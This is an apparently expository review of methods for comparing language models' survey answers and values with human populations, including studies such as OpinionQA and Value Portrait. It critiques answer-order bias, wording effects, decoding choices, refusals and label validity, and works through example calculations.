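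For ordered scales, the Wasserstein distance is usually the best single choice, ideally reported next to the raw distributions. For options without an order, such as a list of political parties, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so never becomes infinite. Distances for small groups also need a margin of error. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with demographic groups that can have as few as 15 respondents, and estimates the uncertainty by redrawing each group's answers 1,000 times and recomputing the distance each time.

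### OpinionQA and the American public

Santurkar and colleagues introduced the representativeness score with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls on subjects from guns to automation. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it, defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and party. They measured the probability each model gave each answer letter.

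All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to widen the gap. When the answer options were in random order, OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.80 for closeness to the public, while its feedback-trained successor text-davinci-003 scored 0.68.

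The effect in the job-security example is part of the reason. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared it with a sharpened version of each political group's answers, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most popular answer. The model came close to the sharpened versions of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which no real group of Democrats would do. A researcher who looked only at the most common answers would have called the model highly representative of Democrats.

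Models without feedback training gave answers closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Every model poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but it still matched some groups better than others.

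These leanings were fairly small. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, a gap half as large as the one between davinci and text-davinci-003. A model can also score high without capturing anyone's opinions. Ada was the closest model to all five ideological groups, though it had just 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against davinci's 175 billion. Random guessing scores 0.87 in the job-security example, so ada may have done well by spreading its answers across the options.

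OpenAI and AI21 Labs have since replaced these models, but researchers still use the measure. *Reward Model Perspectives* extends it to reward models, which score replies during training in place of human raters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies it to public opinion in Asia. Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating the score as a target. A model that matched a group perfectly would reproduce its prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

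### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

OpinionQA covered one country. Wightman and colleagues, at Ghent University, asked whether models are closer to some Europeans than to others, and whether country or social position matters more. They compared the answers of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey with those of ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. (One of the ten is Mistral Medium 3.5 at a second level of reasoning effort.)

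The comparison covered 47 questions, including the 21 items of the short PVQ. The others were about topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. Three questions had three wordings each, which brought the total to 53 items. Each model answered every item 20 times in free text, and a set of rules extracted the scale point from each reply. The rules were right for 97.6% of the 127 replies that the researchers checked by hand.

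The share of refused or invalid answers ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. For each of eight items, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions, at least one model never answered. Wightman and colleagues dropped these items from the main analysis, leaving 45. People also skipped some of the same questions, and about 15% did not place themselves on a left-right scale. Dropping such items makes the models comparable, but it also removes some topics where they might differ most from people.

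On all the items that each model answered, the average per-person scores were:

| Model | Score | Refused or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.746 | 20.8% |
| Mistral Large | 0.717 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.705 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.695 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.634 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.632 | 1.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high effort | 0.614 | 11.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium effort | 0.610 | 9.5% |
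| GPT-5.2 | 0.609 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.607 | 4.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large have the highest scores, and Wightman and colleagues name all three, in different parts of the paper, as models that tend towards the middle of the scale. The per-person score rewards answers near the median, which is often near the middle, so these models may lead more because they answer cautiously than because they agree with people. The scores therefore don't rank how well models share European values.

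The scores are also less precise than they look. When Wightman and colleagues resampled only the respondents, DeepSeek V4's score on the 45 items stayed between 0.608 and 0.609. When they also resampled the model's 20 answers, it ranged from 0.594 to 0.650, because the most frequent answer changed on about half of the items. But the differences between groups of people remained stable, and the researchers rightly put more weight on those.

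Averaged over the ten models, scores differed most between countries, with Swedes scoring 0.09 higher than Bulgarians. On a six-point question, this means the models' answers were about half a step closer to Swedes' answers than to Bulgarians'. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored highest, and some Balkan and Baltic countries lowest.

Within the population as a whole, religion made the largest difference. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and non-religious people scored higher than religious ones. People who felt financially comfortable scored about 0.04 higher than those who were struggling. Scores also rose with education and political interest. Women scored only about 0.01 higher than men. People on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in cities, so the high scorers only partly fit the picture of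 an urban elite. For age, the models differed so much that whether young or old people scored higher depended mainly on the model.

The religious differences may come largely from a few topics. Most models either refuse questions about gay rights and gender equality or answer in favour of equal rights, which puts them further from people with traditional views. Differences in how strongly people express themselves could also contribute. To test this, Wightman and colleagues computed the scores of an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. Some groups scored higher with it than others, but not in a pattern that could explain the main results.

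Countries differ in their mix of education, income and religion, but this explains little of the gap between countries such as Sweden and Bulgaria. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give all countries roughly the same mix, the spread between countries barely changed. For GPT-5.5, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Something else about the countries must account for the gap, perhaps their politics or media.

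They then tried to predict individual scores. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation between people, at least as much as 15 social characteristics together. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. A model's average closeness to Swedes is therefore a fairly poor guide to how close it is to a particular Swede.

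The result also depends on which questions are used to measure values. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 PVQ items, country explained much less for most models. Two people in different countries may care equally about security in the abstract and still disagree about gay couples adopting children. A developer who wants a model to serve Europeans equally well would see mainly national gaps with the broader set of questions, but mainly social gaps with the PVQ items alone.

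### Placing models among types of people

Instead of starting from countries or social groups, researchers can sort people by their values and see which type a model resembles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, did this with 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Each model answered 242 questions in 625 invented situations, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. The researchers converted all the answers, human and machine, into scores on the ten Schwartz values. They then grouped the people into five clusters with similar scores:

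| Cluster | Share of people | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0.17 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0.50 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 0.32 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0.32 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 0.69 |

The paper lists individual results for 12 closed models. Nine of them were closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest type, which scores high on Stimulation, Power and Self-Direction. Zhang and colleagues report that the closed models lay an average of 0.98 from the human average, but the 12 distances they list average 0.95. Ten smaller open-weight models averaged 0.75. The average distance between people was 0.53.

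Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's distribution of scores with those of whole countries, using a version of the Wasserstein distance that covers several values at once. The two most different countries were 0.48 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from a shift in the average and the rest from differences in spread. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have "crystallized" into a narrow set of values outside the range of human diversity.

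The evidence supports the weaker claim that many models' average scores differ from every country's average. Individuals vary much more than country averages do, so a model can differ from every country's average and still resemble many people. Zhang and colleagues describe the Dynamic Challenger cluster as outside the natural range of human values, although about one respondent in ten belongs to it.

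The clusters may also partly reflect how people use rating scales. The scoring that Zhang and colleagues describe leaves out Schwartz's correction for this. The Quiet Conformist scores low on all ten values, as would people who give low ratings to everything. A model that rates most things as important would also be far from the average, whatever its priorities.

A more basic problem is how the survey questions were matched to Schwartz's ten values. The World Values Survey was not designed to measure all ten, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, decide by majority vote which value each question reflects. Some of the models they studied came from the same families as these judges.

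One of the questions asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. Schwartz's theory would suggest labelling it Benevolence, since friends are people close to oneself. All five models labelled it Stimulation and Conformity, and Zhang and colleagues treated their agreement as a sign of high confidence. A respondent or model that calls friends "very important" therefore scores higher on Stimulation, the value of seeking excitement. If other questions have similar labels, the high Stimulation scores of so many models may come partly from the labelling. Researchers could test this by having people who know the theory label the questions, or by giving the models the PVQ, for which Schwartz specified the value behind each item.

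## Testing whether a survey result about a model holds up

How a researcher asks a question can change a model's score as much as which questions they choose. Suppose a model calls job security "very important", which puts it close to cautious respondents. Before describing the model as cautious, researchers should check that its answer stays the same when they reorder the options, reword the question or use a different method to get the answer. The checks below start with the simplest.

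### Swap the order and the labels

In many studies, the options carry letters and the model picks a letter. It may favour a letter or a position whatever the option says. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this in all 43 models they tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. Then they shuffled the answers, kept the letters in place, and calculated:

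A-bias = (average probability of choosing the option labelled A) − 1 ÷ (number of options)

Each answer appears as option A in turn, so an unbiased model scores 0. A model that picks A 80% of the time on two-option questions scores 0.3. The bias was strongest in small models.

Averaging over the shuffled orders cancels the bias, and little other pattern remained in the models' answers. Models without instruction training gave almost equal probability to every answer on every question. They were as likely to answer yes as no when asked whether they had given birth in the past year, although most people answer no. The answers of instruction-trained models varied more from question to question but mostly came no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

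This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the OpinionQA results. A model that spreads its answers evenly will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that people over 65 and widowed people were poorly represented, and in the Pew polls these are the age and marital groups whose answers are furthest from an even split.

However, the census questions are a poor test of values. They ask about things a model doesn't have, such as sex, income and health insurance, so an even split is about as sensible an answer as it could give. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, where models tended to appear closer to groups whose answers were more evenly divided.

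Newer models often answer more consistently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of whether models give way to users, also tested the effect of answer order. In 82.7% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with the options flipped. Listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5-mini was a large exception, favouring the last option by 23.3 points on yes/no questions and the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view in open form.

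The order of the options still commonly affects the choices of open-weight models. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 set-ups of such models and found this effect in all 18 that gave enough usable answers. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight leaned away from it, so no single correction would suit them all.

Even a small bias toward one position matters if a benchmark usually puts the option that raises the score there. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) placed 20 models on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes using 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options in a fixed order. An automatic rule could identify the option that raises the score in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that merely prefers second options would therefore appear to hold a value. A pilot test found no substantial order effect, but its details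 are lost, and the researchers plan a rerun with the options swapped. Swapping doubles the number of answers to collect, but they conclude from earlier studies that, on a fixed budget, swaps are a better use of money than repeats in the same order.

### Reword the question

Wording affects people's answers too, and survey researchers know which way particular changes shift them. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers shift the same way, using 2,578 pairs of questions built from Pew polls. Some pairs differed in ways that change people's answers, such as opening with "Wouldn't you agree", replacing "not allow" with "forbid", or leaving out the middle option. Others differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters, which barely affect people's answers.

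None of the nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, followed the human pattern on every kind of change, and all nine shifted their answers significantly in response to misspellings. Training on human feedback tended to make models less sensitive to the changes that affect people's answers and more sensitive to typing errors. Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from older studies and did not ask people the same pairs of questions, so they could compare the direction of the shifts but not their size. These models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to assume that pollsters' corrections for human habits work on models.

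A more demanding test rewords an item so that the same attitude calls for the opposite answer. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 300 personality items of both kinds to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. If F is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and R the average answer to the reversed ones, then:

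trait = midpoint + (F − R) ÷ 2

response bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − midpoint

On a five-point scale, a respondent who averages 4 both on items worded for a trait and on items worded against it has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1, because they tend to agree with both. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number to every item. Commercial models were less biased than open ones but more biased than the average person.

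Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, so their percentages may not hold for values. The PVQ can have the same problem, though, because every portrait describes someone who cares about the value in question. Its scores therefore need Schwartz's correction for generally high ratings.

A comparison between models can hold up even when changes in framing shift their scores. Didenko and colleagues varied the role the model played, the topic, the language and the randomness of its replies. Scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Such results support "this model is more secular than that one" better than "this model is as secular as Sweden". However, a fixed preference for second options would also produce a stable ranking, so this is one more reason to swap the order of the options first.

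### Compare short answers with reasoned ones, and greedy decoding with sampling

A researcher can ask for a number alone, or for a justification followed by a number. They must also choose how each word is picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, while sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities. If a model gives "agree" a 60% probability on each of ten questions, sampling produces about six agreements and greedy decoding produces ten.

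Libovický varied both choices with four small open models. Each answered 143 items from the World Values Survey in a single conversation, so that one run resembled one respondent's interview. In English, the mean squared differences from American respondents were:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoned, greedy | Reasoned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
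| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

On the same measure, Americans are 0.016 from Germans and 0.046 from Iranians, and Britons are 0.022 from Czechs. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral is also 0.022 from Americans, so a researcher could report that the model is about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are. With greedy decoding and the same prompt, Mistral is 0.188 from Americans, about four times the distance between Americans and Iranians.

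Sampling brought all four models' answers closer to those of Americans with either prompt. Part of this gain may be arithmetic. A single greedy answer can be at an extreme of the scale, while the average of many varied answers tends towards the middle, where many human averages lie.

Reasoning had no such consistent effect. Combined with sampling, it helped three models but doubled EuroLLM's distance. Libovický recommends reasoning with sampling because it resembles ordinary use and gave the best match with people. The first reason is sound, but the second is risky because a researcher who picks the set-up with the best match has partly decided the result in advance.

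Greedy decoding, which turns off random sampling, doesn't guarantee the same reply twice. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which a large open model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs with greedy decoding.

The format matters more when the model writes freely. Chetvergov and colleagues presented the same situations in three ways, asking models to rate ready-made replies, choose between them, or write their own. They ranked the ten Schwartz values by how strongly each kind of answer favoured them. The ranking from ratings typically correlated .73 with the ranking from choices and .43 with the ranking from free text. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about support and financial advice, but chose a different reply in every direct comparison and wrote its own answer about legal options and safety. Software assigned the values to the free text, so labelling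 errors may explain part of the weaker correlation.

### Count the refusals

Refusals do little harm when they are rare and scattered. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), refusals and unusable replies made up 1.6% to 6.1% of three small models' free-text answers to opinion questions. Reasoning reduced them from 123 to 69 for Gemma 12B and from 41 to 10 for Llama 8B. A higher rate can determine the result. If a model refuses a yes/no question 20% of the time and answers yes in 70% of the rest, its share of yes answers could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on how it would have answered when it refused.

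An overall rate also hides refusals that cluster on a few topics, as they did in Wightman and colleagues' comparison, so researchers should report a rate for each question.

Unreadable answers also need careful handling. Chetvergov and colleagues treated them as missing and reported a result only if at least 80% of the answers in each of their four collections of situations were usable. For 18 of the 35 set-ups, they could not compare ratings with choices. If they had scored the unreadable answers as neutral, some of these models would have appeared to have no preferences.

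### Examine how the answers hang together

A model can give the right answers on average in the wrong combinations. Among people, support for a larger role for religion tends to go with the view that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický tests for such links with a measure called self-correlation distance:

1. Run the whole questionnaire many times and treat each run as one respondent.
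2. For every pair of questions, calculate how strongly the answers correlate across runs. The result is a table with one row and one column per question.
3. Build the same table for a country, using its survey respondents.
4. Subtract one table from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

distance = √(sum over all cells of (model's correlation − people's correlation)²)

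If the pairwise correlations between answers to three questions are .3, .1 and 0 among people but .8, .7 and .6 across a model's runs, the differences are .5, .6 and .6, and their squares add up to 0.97. Each pair appears twice in a correlation table, so the distance between the two tables is √1.94, or about 1.39. The distance would be the same even if the model's average answers matched people's exactly.

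The published distances are evidently on a different scale from this example, so they can only be compared with each other. Distances between countries range from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral with reasoning and sampling matched Americans most closely on average answers, but its distance from them was 1.62. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other, especially on social and political questions. The overall strength of its correlations was 2.80, against 1.66 for Americans. A run with one conservative answer was likely to contain many more, whereas Americans mix their views more freely. The average across runs could still be close to the American average because the runs differed from one another.

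With the same prompt and decoding, Llama 3's correlations were almost as strong as the human ones (1.70), but its distance was still 1.29, which means that many of its correlations were between the wrong questions.

A weakness of the measure itself is that two tables of weak correlations cannot be far apart, whatever patterns they contain. When Llama 3 answered with only a number, its answers were weakly correlated, and its distances from Germany, Iran and China were 0.93 to 0.96, roughly the distance between the United States and Iran. Libovický writes that models consistently exceeded the human range, but these distances come close to it.

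All four models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than current commercial systems, so 0.188 is not an estimate of how far a current model is from Americans. The choice of decoding may also affect larger models less. But the experiment shows that this choice can reverse a conclusion, so anyone who reports a distance for a newer model should test it with both decoding methods.

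Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, add reference points that make such figures easier to interpret. They asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 World Values Survey questions in the role of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. They also tested a version trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. The trained version came closer to every group's answers than the unmodified model did. The researchers then compared the pattern of correlations between questions with the human pattern:

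| Compared with the human pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 trained on each group's posts | .09 |
| Phi-3 told to answer as a member of each group | .16 |
| Survey data with the links between questions shuffled away | about 0 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | .999 |

The version with the better average answers again had the worse structure. Both results are rough because each correlation is calculated from the averages of only ten groups.

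### Assigning values to a model

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) reach a much more favourable result. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten values, which they briefly described. For each value, the models answered each of the PVQ's 40 questions 100 times. The researchers combined the answers into a simulated population and drew a map on which values that go together lie close to each other. They rotated and resized this map to fit one from human studies, then scored the fit as 1 minus the remaining mismatch.

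The resulting scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, and all seven models reproduced Schwartz's circle. The average score depended on the make-up of the population. It was 0.79 when each value had an equal share. Up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and the average rose to 0.83 when the model without a value prompt represented them.

Some of this result may reflect reading comprehension. The prompt for Power includes status and control over people and resources, and the PVQ's Power portraits describe much the same person. But the prompt does not include that such a person cares less about equality, and the models inferred relationships of this kind themselves. The links between values and answers about charity, personality and everyday behaviour also resembled those found in people.

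In a further test, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description with a completed PVQ, so the model had to infer the values. The average correlation with the human links between values and behaviour fell from .59 to .42. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as before, but Qwen3-235B dropped from .56 to .17, so some models evidently depend on having the value stated explicitly.

### Sorting the same moral statements

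*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used Q methodology, in which participants sort statements by priority and the researcher looks for people who sort them alike. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, and the top column held only eight. Because nobody could put every statement at the top, a general tendency to agree had no effect. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two levels of randomness, and software divided their rankings into the same columns.

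The people fell into three groups. The largest (22 people) put the most weight on empathy and protection, the second (8) on civic decency, and the third (5) on liberty and accountability. The researchers mapped how the statements relate to each other in the human sorts and in each model's repeated sorts. GPT-5.1's map matched the human one best, at .37, where 1 is perfect, although its rankings correlated only .47 with each other. Models with more consistent rankings did not match better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings were almost identical from run to run (.997), but its match was .07. Two Qwen3 models gave the same ranking every time, so the researchers could not map their sorts.

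These low figures are hard to interpret because the human map reflects disagreements between people, while a model's map reflects small changes between runs of one model. A simpler comparison, between each model's average ranking and the three human viewpoints, avoids this problem, but the matches were also weak, with a median of .14 and a maximum of .33. When Zheng, Ren and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, however, its average rankings before and after correlated at only .10 with randomness turned off and .30 with it on. A ranking that changes this much with the wording can't be expected to match anyone's closely, so the weak match is little evidence of which values GPT-5.1 favours.

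### Whether the findings conflict

For the most part, these studies measure different things. A human population varies because its members hold different values. Yehudai and colleagues created such variation by assigning values. Libovický and Zheng, Ren and colleagues did not, so their runs differed mainly through random word choice. There is little reason to expect random variation to follow the human pattern. The answers of one person who filled in the PVQ a hundred times might not reproduce Schwartz's circle either.

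The most plausible reading is that models have learned how values correlate in people and can apply this when prompted to. This is evidence of what a model can imitate, but not of which values it favours without such a prompt.

Researchers disagree about simulating populations with language models. Yehudai and colleagues consider value-prompted models a promising stand-in for human participants, while Williams and colleagues recovered very little of the human structure when their prompts named a nationality or political camp. The difference could come from the prompts, from the small size of Phi-3, or from the task, since ten broad value scores are easier to get right than the links between 175 questions. Giving the value prompts to the same seven models with World Values Survey questions would help separate these explanations.

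## Building test items that people's own values confirm

A model can answer an item the same way under every rewording and still get a misleading value score, because the item may not measure the value it is labeled with. Schwartz wrote each PVQ portrait for a particular value and tested the questionnaire on people. Most benchmarks for language models are instead built by collecting texts and asking annotators, or another model, to tag each one with a value.

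### Perceived and held values

Such a tag records a perceived value, the value a reader sees in the text. A held value is one that matters to the people who agree with the text. For example, most readers would probably give a Security tag to the advice that the insurance clerk should have a year's savings before resigning. But ambitious people might agree with the advice because savings give the new studio a better chance, while security-minded people might find resigning reckless even with the savings. Agreeing with the advice would then be a sign of Achievement, even if most readers tagged it Security.

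Researchers can use perceived values to study what message users take from a reply. Held values matter when researchers infer a model's values from the statements it endorses, as they would infer a person's values from a questionnaire.

A tag can also make a sentence about a value look like an endorsement of it. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit, had annotators mark a sentence as expressing a value even if it violated that value, then label its stance separately. Without the stance label, a complaint about pointless rules would be tagged only as Conformity.

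Readers also disagree about which values they see in a text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X on 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten. All the raters first completed a training exercise and a short test, but two people's ratings of the same post still correlated only .20 on average, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated .17 with people's. All the raters of one post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it and none saw Tradition, but they were split on Humility.

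The figure of .20 overstates the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each notice one value, but not the same one, their ratings have a slightly negative correlation. Pairs who both see no values agree perfectly, but the calculation has to leave them out.

Some of the disagreement came from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including Achievement and Stimulation, how strongly people held the value predicted how readily they saw it in posts. Chance would produce about one such link in 19 tests. The label a rater gives therefore depends on the rater as well as the text, and a few annotators with similar priorities could bias a whole benchmark.

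Epstein and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on the 600 posts on which raters agreed most. Its correlation with individual raters rose to .29, about as high as the correlation for the average of eight people's ratings. Giving the model each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to .33. A model can evidently learn what American raters tend to see in a post, but this one needed their ratings to do so.

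### Which values models confuse

Researchers often use models to label values without such training. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) does this for Reddit debates, citing earlier work in which models given social science definitions produced labels close to human ones. But even a model that agreed perfectly with human annotators would only reproduce the values those annotators perceive, and models also make systematic errors.

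Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, measured these errors with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Twenty models named the main value in each text and two alternatives. Their first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among their three choices 89% of the time. About half of the errors landed on a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle. Several went mostly in one direction:

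| Value of the text | Model's label | Share of texts | Share for the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

One-way errors are worse for measurement than random ones because they don't cancel out. Across all 20 models, they made the collection of texts look 4.9 percentage points more open to change and 3.0 points less conservative (in Schwartz's sense) than its reference labels indicate. If the clerk's adviser recommends serving out the notice period because the contract requires it, a judge model that makes these errors might well record Security instead of Conformity. The errors also differ between models, so a researcher who changes the judge may also change the measured profile of the model being judged. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B,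 for example, labelled 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence.

The reference labels also came from models, so this is partly a test of models against models. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed. The two agreed on just a third of the texts they both labelled, so the selected texts are probably clearer than ordinary ones.

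However, two people labelled every text independently, and at least one of them chose the reference label for 95% of the texts. On the 611 texts where both chose it, the models' accuracy rose only to 71%, and they still confused the same values. A single annotator matched the reference label 78% of the time, which is better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemma-4-26B (86%). The annotators had definitions and examples, while the models saw only the names of the values, so better instructions might close some of the gap.

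### Checking labels against the values people hold

Han and colleagues tested whether the labels in two existing benchmarks match the values people hold. Crowdworkers had labelled the everyday actions in ValueNet, and language models had labelled the dialogues in FULCRA. Han and colleagues took 20 items from each benchmark and showed each item to 40 people, who also filled in the PVQ. For ValueNet, people answered whether they would do or say the same thing. For FULCRA, they rated how likely they were to reply as a character in the dialogue did. A label passed if these answers had a significant correlation above 0.3 with people's PVQ scores for the labelled value.

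One ValueNet label (5%) and two FULCRA labels (10%) passed. One that failed was ValueNet's Universalism label for a sentence about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime. People who valued Universalism more were less likely to say yes to that sentence.

Han and colleagues think the other labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes, but the check is too small to establish that. With 20 items, the 95% confidence interval around 5% reaches about 25%, and the one around 10% about 32%. With 40 raters, the check would also miss a true correlation of .2 about three quarters of the time. And if nearly everyone agrees with a kind remark, agreement can't show who values Benevolence most, even though the remark plainly expresses it.

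The items did not clearly track other values either. Nine of the ValueNet items and 11 of the FULCRA items correlated with at least one of the ten values, but chance alone would produce about eight in each group if the values were independent. The check is a good reason not to assume that perceived labels match the values people hold, but it provides little evidence about how often the two differ.

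### How Value Portrait chooses its items

Han and colleagues built Value Portrait to label test items by the values people hold rather than the values people perceive in the items. They began with about 1.1 million questions that people had asked chatbots, a Reddit forum about personal disputes, or the advice column Dear Abby. They reduced these to 104 questions, 26 from each of four sources, by using length limits, a model to find questions that touch many values, and a final reading by hand.

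GPT-4o then wrote five short replies to each question, which gave 520 items. Han and colleagues had first asked it for replies that expressed a given value, but only 9 of 80 correlated with the intended value in people. For instance, a reply meant to express Power advised a lonely person to seek out influential circles. For the final set, they asked for realistic and divisive replies without naming any value.

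Next, 681 people recruited online used the PVQ's six-point scale to rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts. Each reply received about 46 ratings. The raters filled in the 21-item PVQ last so it would not influence their ratings. Han and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly or gave the same answer throughout.

Finally, they correlated the ratings of each reply with the raters' scores on each of the ten values. One of the questions asks what to do about feeling lonely, and the reply suggests getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Its correlations were:

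| Value | Correlation | Beyond 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +.49 | Yes |
| Power | +.37 | Yes |
| Hedonism | +.29 | No |
| Conformity | +.08 | No |
| Stimulation | +.05 | No |
| Security | −.25 | No |
| Universalism | −.27 | No |
| Self-Direction | −.29 | No |
| Benevolence | −.34 | Yes |
| Tradition | −.40 | Yes |

People who valued Benevolence more found this reply less like their own thinking, so it counts as an item for Achievement and Power. Many readers would instead label it Benevolence, because it is about people close to oneself. The reply may appeal to people who see old contacts as a resource, or the correlations may be partly luck. Other items are easier to understand. For example, advice to involve a trusted adult when a friend is taking drugs correlates .53 with Conformity.

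To test a model, researchers ask it the question the raters answered, in three wordings and with the options in both orders. The scores include Schwartz's correction for generally high ratings and count only positive links. Han and colleagues found 549 links beyond 0.3 in either direction. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports that 286 of these are positive. The negative links could have served as reversed items.

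### How many links are chance

Pairing 520 replies with ten values gives 5,200 correlations to test. Han and colleagues kept those beyond 0.3 with p below .05, and they report no correction for testing so many. Their paper doesn't estimate how many would pass by luck, but the design allows a rough calculation. For a correlation of 0.3 among 46 raters:

t = 0.3 × √(46 − 2) ÷ √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 2.09

If a reply and a value are unrelated, a result at least this far from zero turns up about 4.3% of the time, so the expected number of chance links is:

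5,200 × 0.043 ≈ 220

Han and colleagues found 549 links, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them, and a held-out test by Song and colleagues supports a real but small association. But as many as 40% of the links could be spurious.

The problem is worse for some values than others. Each value would have about 11 positive links by chance (520 × 0.021). Power has 64, but Self-Direction has only 11, so the count provides no evidence that any of Self-Direction's items are genuine. The items for Benevolence come from only 11 of the 104 questions, those for Tradition from 10, and those for Security from 14.

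Han and colleagues give two arguments for the items' validity, but neither resolves this objection. First, every item correlates at least 0.3 with its value. They selected the items for that reason, so the correlations would be lower on average in a new sample. Second, when a reply correlates with two values in the same direction, the two values tend to be neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Random ratings would tend to show the same pattern, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours.

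The threshold also discards real links. Han and colleagues write that 46 raters give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but the usual formula gives about 53%, and reaching 80% would take about 85 raters. The short PVQ is also noisy. With the average alpha of .57 that Schwartz reports, a true correlation of .4 would shrink to about .3 even if the ratings of the replies were perfect.

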